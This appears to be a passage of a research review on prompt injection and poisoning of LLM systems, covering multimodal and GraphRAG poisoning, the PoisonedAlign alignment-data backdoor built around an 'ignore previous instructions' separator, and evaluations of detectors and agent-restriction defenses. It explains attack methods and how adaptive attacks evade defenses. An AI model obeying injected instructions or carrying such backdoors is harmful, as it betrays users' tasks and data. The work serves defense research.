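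*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines three layers of defense, which reduced the success rate of the malicious texts that the PoisonedRAG team released from 79% to 1%. The researchers then designed an adaptive attack that left out the copied question and gave each document a plausible title. All 500 documents got past the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when there was no defense. The 1% figure therefore applies to one set of texts and is little evidence of how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about it.

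### Gong's work on images and graphs

Gong coauthored two papers that extend these attacks to other kinds of RAG. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer questions about photographs by retrieving pairs of images and texts. An attacker might want such a system to answer "Buckingham Palace" when a user asks about a photo of the White House. The simpler version of the attack pairs a copy of the user's photo with a false description. A moderator could notice the mismatch, so a stealthier version starts with a generated image that fits the false description and changes its pixels slightly until the retriever treats it as similar to the user's photo. This version requires access to the retriever's parameters.

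The simple version succeeded 98% of the time on average across eight models, and the stealthy version 90%, with five malicious pairs per question among 481,782 clean ones. PoisonedRAG, which ignores the user's photo, never succeeded in the same test. The setting favors the attacker, as it did for PoisonedRAG, because the system retrieved only three pairs. The attacker also started from the exact photo in the user's question, which is unrealistic if people upload their own pictures. The paper calls its attack the first of its kind, but *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) had appeared a month earlier.

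One defense, retrieving by text alone, cut the simple attack's success rate from 100% to 40% on a smaller set of questions, but accuracy without an attack fell from 95% to 15%. Another, cleaning the images, worked well only against the stealthy attack. It took 23 hours on four high-end processors and lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%. A newer defense, *DSPrompt* (2026), adjusts the embeddings so that malicious pairs rank lower. It reduced the stealthy attack's success rate to 12% without training on that attack.

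The other paper, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), is about GraphRAG, which uses an LLM to turn documents into a network of entities and relations. One such relation is that the malware Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection. *GraphRAG under Fire* found that PoisonedRAG works less well on this kind of system. On questions about cybersecurity, its success rate was 97.4% on ordinary RAG and 68.4% on GraphRAG. The LLM that builds the network sometimes drops or corrects false claims, and the retriever favors entities with many connections, which a newly invented claim lacks. *KEPo* (2026) also reports that ordinary poisoning works poorly on GraphRAG.

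GraphRAG resists the older attack, but it is not safer in general. Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits the relations in the network. The attacker plants a false relation that several questions depend on, rather than a false answer to each question. If the network links Stuxnet to the wrong technique, for example, the answers on how to detect it and how to stop it may both be wrong. The attacker also adds supporting relations so that the false entity looks well connected. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing less than 0.05% of the source text cut a GraphRAG system's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

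### Poisoning the training data

Gong's group has also corrupted models directly, as in its earlier work on federated learning and BadEncoder. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024), by Zedian Shao, Hongbin Liu, Jaden Mu and Gong, applies this idea to prompt injection in an attack called PoisonedAlign.

Alignment is the stage of training that teaches a model to respond as people want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts with good responses. In preference alignment, each example has two responses, and the model learns to favor the better one. PoisonedAlign takes two ordinary examples, with prompts p₁ and p₂ and responses r₁ and r₂, and joins the prompts with a separator z from a prompt injection attack:

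- prompt: p₁ ⊕ z ⊕ p₂
- preferred response: r₂
- rejected response: r₁

For example, p₁ might ask for a summary and p₂ for a translation, with an instruction between them to ignore previous instructions. The example trains the model to translate and skip the summary. After enough such examples, the model tends to follow whatever instruction comes last. The structure of a prompt injection serves as the trigger, in place of the fixed trigger an ordinary backdoor needs, so the attacker doesn't need to know what tasks the model will be given later.

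Shao and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 clean examples, with or without 100 poisoned examples. They then ran the combined attack on the 49 pairs of tasks from the 2023 benchmark. They report the usual attack success value (ASV) and a stricter one, which counts an attack as successful only if the model also fails to do the user's task. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a public alignment dataset. They used supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini and preference alignment for the other models.

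| Model | ASV, clean | ASV, poisoned | Strict ASV, clean | Strict ASV, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline result, an increase of 0.33 for Llama-3 on a second dataset, uses the strict measure. The increase was 0.15 on the usual measure. The two differ because the clean model often did both the user's task and the attacker's, while the poisoned model dropped the user's. Poisoning therefore did more to stop the model from doing the user's task than to make it do the attacker's.

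Poisoning hardly changed ordinary performance. Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.634 after clean training and 0.636 after poisoned training, and its score on a set of math problems fell from 0.766 to 0.753. A developer who checked only such benchmarks would not notice the poisoning.

Two existing backdoor detectors didn't solve the problem either. BEAT checks inputs as they arrive. In one test on the preference-trained Llama-3, with a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 98% of combined attacks but only 16% of naive ones. BAIT, which examines the model itself, gave clean and poisoned models almost identical scores and flagged both.

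The case is weakest on how an attacker would get enough poisoned examples into the training data. Shao and colleagues suggest publishing a poisoned dataset online, working as a paid annotator, or sending a chatbot prompts that contain injections and approving the responses that obey them. Each of these is possible, but poisoning 10% of the data is a lot. In the full HH-RLHF dataset of 169,352 examples, it would take about 17,000 poisoned ones. The researchers chose 10% because the effect levels off at around that point, so the results show roughly the attack's maximum effect. A developer could also search the data for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", although an attacker could reword them. The paper leaves open how well the attack works on models with defenses specific to prompt injection. By comparison, an attacker who targets RAG may need only one web page that the system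 reads.

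## How far do defenses against prompt injection protect applications?

There are two kinds of defenses against prompt injection. Prevention is meant to keep the LLM on the user's task even when the data contain an injection, and detection is meant to spot contaminated data before the LLM uses them. In the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested five defenses of each kind and concluded that none of the ten was sufficient. Gong's group has since built stronger defenses and argued for harder tests. Several defenses that looked good at first, including one of the group's own, have done badly in such tests.

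### The first ten defenses

The five prevention defenses change the prompt. The table shows each one's average effect on GPT-4 under the combined attack across the seven target tasks. The last column gives the change in GPT-4's score on the user's task without an attack.

| Defense | What it does | ASV under attack | Change without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 | |
| Paraphrasing | Has the LLM reword the data first | 0.21 | −0.14 |
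| Instructional prevention | Warns the LLM that someone may try to change its instruction | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Retokenization | Breaks rarer words into smaller pieces | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Sandwich prevention | Repeats the instruction after the data | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Delimiters | Puts quotation marks around the data | 0.48 | −0.08 |

Paraphrasing the data weakened the attack most, because rewording breaks up the injection, but it also made GPT-4 perform worse on clean data. GPT-4's score for correcting grammar fell from 0.48 to 0.01, probably because the paraphrasing had already changed the sentences the model was supposed to correct. Its accuracy at identifying hateful messages fell from 0.79 to 0.50.

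The detectors failed in different ways. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each text was safe to pass on, it caught every combined attack but also flagged 15% to 93% of clean texts, depending on the task. Perplexity filters missed most attacks because the injected text was fluent. Another detector checks whether the LLM's response is a valid answer to the user's task. This works when the only valid answers are "spam" and "not spam", but not for summarization, because almost any text could pass as a summary.

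The best of the ten defenses was known-answer detection, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in 2022. Before using a document, the application gives it to an LLM with an instruction such as "Repeat DGDSGNH once while ignoring the following text". The seven letters are a random secret key. If the document is clean, the LLM should print the key. If it contains an injection, the LLM will often follow that instead and omit the key, which lets the application detect the attack.

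This detector missed at most 12% of combined attacks on any target task and wrongly flagged at most 7% of clean texts. But it did much worse against some simpler attacks. When the user wanted grammar corrected and the attacker wanted a sentiment judgment, it missed 86% of fake-completion attacks. The attacks it missed were still effective, with an ASV of 0.88. An LLM can therefore print the key during the check and still obey the injection when it does the real task.

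Even if an application detected and refused every contaminated document, an attacker could block the user's work by contaminating the documents the user needs. Liu and colleagues therefore called for ways to recover the clean data after detecting an attack.

### DataSentinel

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved known-answer detection by training an LLM specifically for the check. The training makes this LLM more vulnerable to prompt injection, so that when the input contains an injection, it more reliably follows it and fails to print the key. This does not harm the application, which uses a different LLM for the user's task.

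The training is a game between an attacker and a defender. Let g be the detection LLM, d the instruction to repeat the key k, and f the application's own LLM. The loss ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ x)) is small when g is likely to print the key after reading x. The simulated attacker looks for contaminated data x̃ that maximize

V(x̃, g) = −ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ x̃)) − α · ℓ(yᵉ, f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃))

where sᵗ is the user's instruction and yᵉ is the output the attacker wants. The first term rewards the attacker for getting the key printed, and the second for getting the injected task done. The defender then chooses g to solve

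min over g of { average of [max over x̃ of V(x̃, g)] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ xᵗ)) }

The defender wants the detector that makes the attacker's best attempt as weak as possible but still prints the key for clean data. The first average is over pairs of target and injected tasks, and the second is over clean data xᵗ. The numbers α and β set the weight of each goal.

Suppose g prints the key with probability 0.9 after reading a doctored résumé, so the attack evades detection. Training g might lower that probability to 0.01. The attacker then searches for new text that makes g print the key again, and the defender retrains g. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternated between the attacker's search and the defender's training for three rounds. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost $0.90.

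DataSentinel wrongly flagged one of 700 clean texts and missed at most 7% of contaminated ones across nine existing attacks. Liu and colleagues then tested it against an adaptive attacker who knew everything except the key. On six of the seven target tasks, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these attacks, while a version trained without the game missed between 16% and 43%.

The exception was sentiment analysis, where DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. In these tests the injected task was also sentiment analysis, so the attacker could push the model toward the wrong answer without including an instruction. DataSentinel can also raise false alarms when the data contains legitimate instructions, for example when a chatbot user pastes in a document along with a note on how to handle it.

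### Other tests of DataSentinel

Outside researchers soon found ways around published defenses. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues found a structural weakness in known-answer detectors, including DataSentinel. When they exploited it, detection rates fell as low as 1.5%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reports that adaptive attacks broke twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

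FLTrust, the group's defense for federated learning, had likewise withstood its designers' own adaptive attack before a later one broke it.

DataSentinel also misses far more injections in ordinary documents than its original tests indicated. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 13 datasets, with injected tasks that a real attacker might choose, such as adding a phishing link or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired. DataSentinel reduced the combined attack's average success rate from 72% to 12%. When an LLM kept rewording the injection in response to the defense, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 99% without a defense.

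DataSentinel also raised many false alarms on long documents. On a task that requires finding the right passage in a long text, the score without an attack fell from 1.0 to 0.08, possibly because DataSentinel was trained on 500 short summarization examples. It missed no attacks on the tasks from the group's own 2023 benchmark. PIArena is not fully independent, because Jinyuan Jia worked on both projects, but that overlap makes the poor results more convincing.

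### A stricter standard

In May 2025, Gong's group examined other researchers' defenses in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025). They argued that existing tests were too easy to pass. Some relied mainly on a single injected task, printing the word "Hacked!". Jia and colleagues wanted tests to cover many target and injected tasks, and they wanted designers to make a serious attempt to break their own defenses with adaptive attacks.

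Jia and colleagues also wanted better evidence that a defense leaves the model useful. Researchers often reported a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the defended model's answer to a reference model's. If the reference model is weak, both a good model and a mediocre one can beat it most of the time. They therefore measured absolute utility, or how well the model's answers match the correct ones.

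Their main examples were StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune an LLM to ignore injections. StruQ teaches it to treat instructions and data as separate parts of the prompt. SecAlign is roughly PoisonedAlign in reverse, since it trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection. Both papers had reported attack success close to zero.

The table gives results for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each cell, the first number is for the 2023 benchmark's tasks and the second is for MMLU-PI, a new test built from MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The optimized attacks use an algorithm to choose the separator, and the adaptive version also imitates the markers the defenses use to separate instructions from data.

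| Model | Utility | ASV, combined attack | ASV, optimized attack | ASV, adaptive optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defenses work well against handwritten attacks and poorly against optimized ones. How much they reduce utility is less clear, because the table compares them with Meta's own model, which had no further training. Some of the loss may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the defenses. When Jia and colleagues started from Meta's base model and compared the defenses with ordinary fine-tuning, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.05.

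They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize system instructions over text in the data. The combined attack still had an ASV of 0.68 on the benchmark tasks and 0.75 on MMLU-PI. When asked directly, the model scored 0.71 and 0.73, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's. Newer models were also vulnerable in tests by Geng and colleagues. On one set of questions, injections with no special separator succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5, 83% on Gemini 3 Pro and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may not describe current ones.

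Detectors had a different measurement problem. Their designers sometimes reported only the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random contaminated text a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose clean texts score 0.1 and 0.2, and contaminated texts score 0.3 and 0.4. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a detector that flags only scores above 0.5 misses both contaminated texts.

Attention Tracker looks for signs that an LLM's attention has moved from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its AUC was 1.00 on both benchmarks, but it missed 69% of combined attacks on MMLU-PI. An adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100% on MMLU-PI and to as much as 96% on the other benchmark. Meta's PromptGuard missed no attacks, but only because it flagged nearly everything, with false positive rates of 0.89 and 0.84.

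Jia and colleagues make a strong case that the earlier tests were too easy, but some of their numbers are rough. Optimized attacks take a lot of computation, so the team ran these attacks on only 50 cases from the benchmark and 25 from MMLU-PI, where a single case changes the result by four percentage points. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the defended models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The team also left DataSentinel, the group's own detector, out of the case studies, even though it was already available.

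The type of attack may matter more than size. SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, was among the better defenses in PIArena. It limited the LLM-reworded attack to a 21% success rate, but lowered average utility without an attack from 0.74 to 0.58.

### Gong's four-part strategy

In his lecture slides *Defenses against Prompt Injection*, Gong adds localization and recovery to the usual prevention and detection. Localization means finding which part of the data the attacker added. This helps investigators understand the attack, and it could let the application remove the injection and continue the user's task. That would address the problem Liu and colleagues raised in 2023, when an application that detected an attack still had to refuse the task.

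The group has worked on several parts of this strategy. SecInfer is a prevention method that uses more computation per answer. It samples several responses to a prompt using different system prompts, then combines them based on the user's task. PromptLocate addresses localization. PromptArmor, which Gong wrote with a larger team that included Dawn Song, uses an LLM to find injected text and remove it before the agent reads the data.

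In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an LLM's internal activations differ when a prompt contains an injected instruction. A simple classifier can therefore detect the attack from these activations, without any fine-tuning and before the LLM writes a response.

PromptArmor had mixed results in PIArena. It did not reduce average utility when there was no attack, but the combined attack still succeeded 58% of the time and the LLM-reworded attack 92%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as banking and travel booking, it cut attack success from 42% to 6%, but the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, 38% instead of 52%. PromptArmor uses an LLM to do the filtering, so its results probably depend a lot on which LLM the developer chooses.

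Combining several defenses makes sense. In the DataSentinel paper, Liu and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make an LLM fully resistant to injections while keeping it generally useful. They also found that a hardened model can resist an attack but still do worse on the user's task. In one test with a StruQ model, only 5% of the attacks that evaded detection got the model to complete the injected task, but its score on the user's task fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

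These conclusions come from joint papers. Gong also commented individually in an October 2024 article from Pratt School of Engineering, though about image generators and deepfakes rather than prompt injection. He said the safety mechanisms of image generators were "not robust or secure enough", since an attacker could slightly change a request and still get harmful content. He said his group was working on better ones, but that "research alone is not going to be enough", because the law always comes after new technology.

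### Limiting what an agent can do

The defenses above try to stop an LLM from following an injection. Another approach assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the damage. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of each command in advance, so that nothing a user typed could become part of the command, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that ordinary software outside the LLM should check what the agent does.

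They also point out that attackers can keep trying. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. Progent, a system that Dawn Song also worked on, sets rules for which tools the agent may use and how. If the rules for this request allow only reading, the agent can't forward anything, however persuasive the email is. CaMeL and ROPE also track where information came from, so if the user asks the agent to pay a friend, these systems can block a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's message.

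Recent tests support restricting an agent's actions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had an LLM revise each injection up to six times, given only how often earlier attempts had worked. Against a GPT-4o mini agent with no defense, 52.4% of these adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, which both restrict actions.

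The difference was greatest when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. An attacker can then write the injection as another item on the list, which doesn't look suspicious. On such tasks, attacks got past each of three filters 46% to 54% of the time, compared with at most 11% for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often allow the agent only to read on these tasks, which presumably also stops it from doing some of what the user asked for.

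The restrictions interfere with legitimate work. Without an attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points.

The evidence is still limited. Ma and three of the coauthors also created ROPE, and an attacker allowed more than six revisions might do better. In a separate test by Narisetty and colleagues with a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, and they note that nobody has yet tested these systems as thoroughly as the defenses that *The Attacker Moves Second* broke.

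Restrictions on actions also can't protect every application. The hiring manager's software only has to print "yes" or "no", and both are allowed. Rules could stop it from emailing the applicants' details to a stranger, but not from printing "yes" because of a doctored résumé. To guard against that, the hiring manager still has to rely on prevention and detection, or read the résumé.
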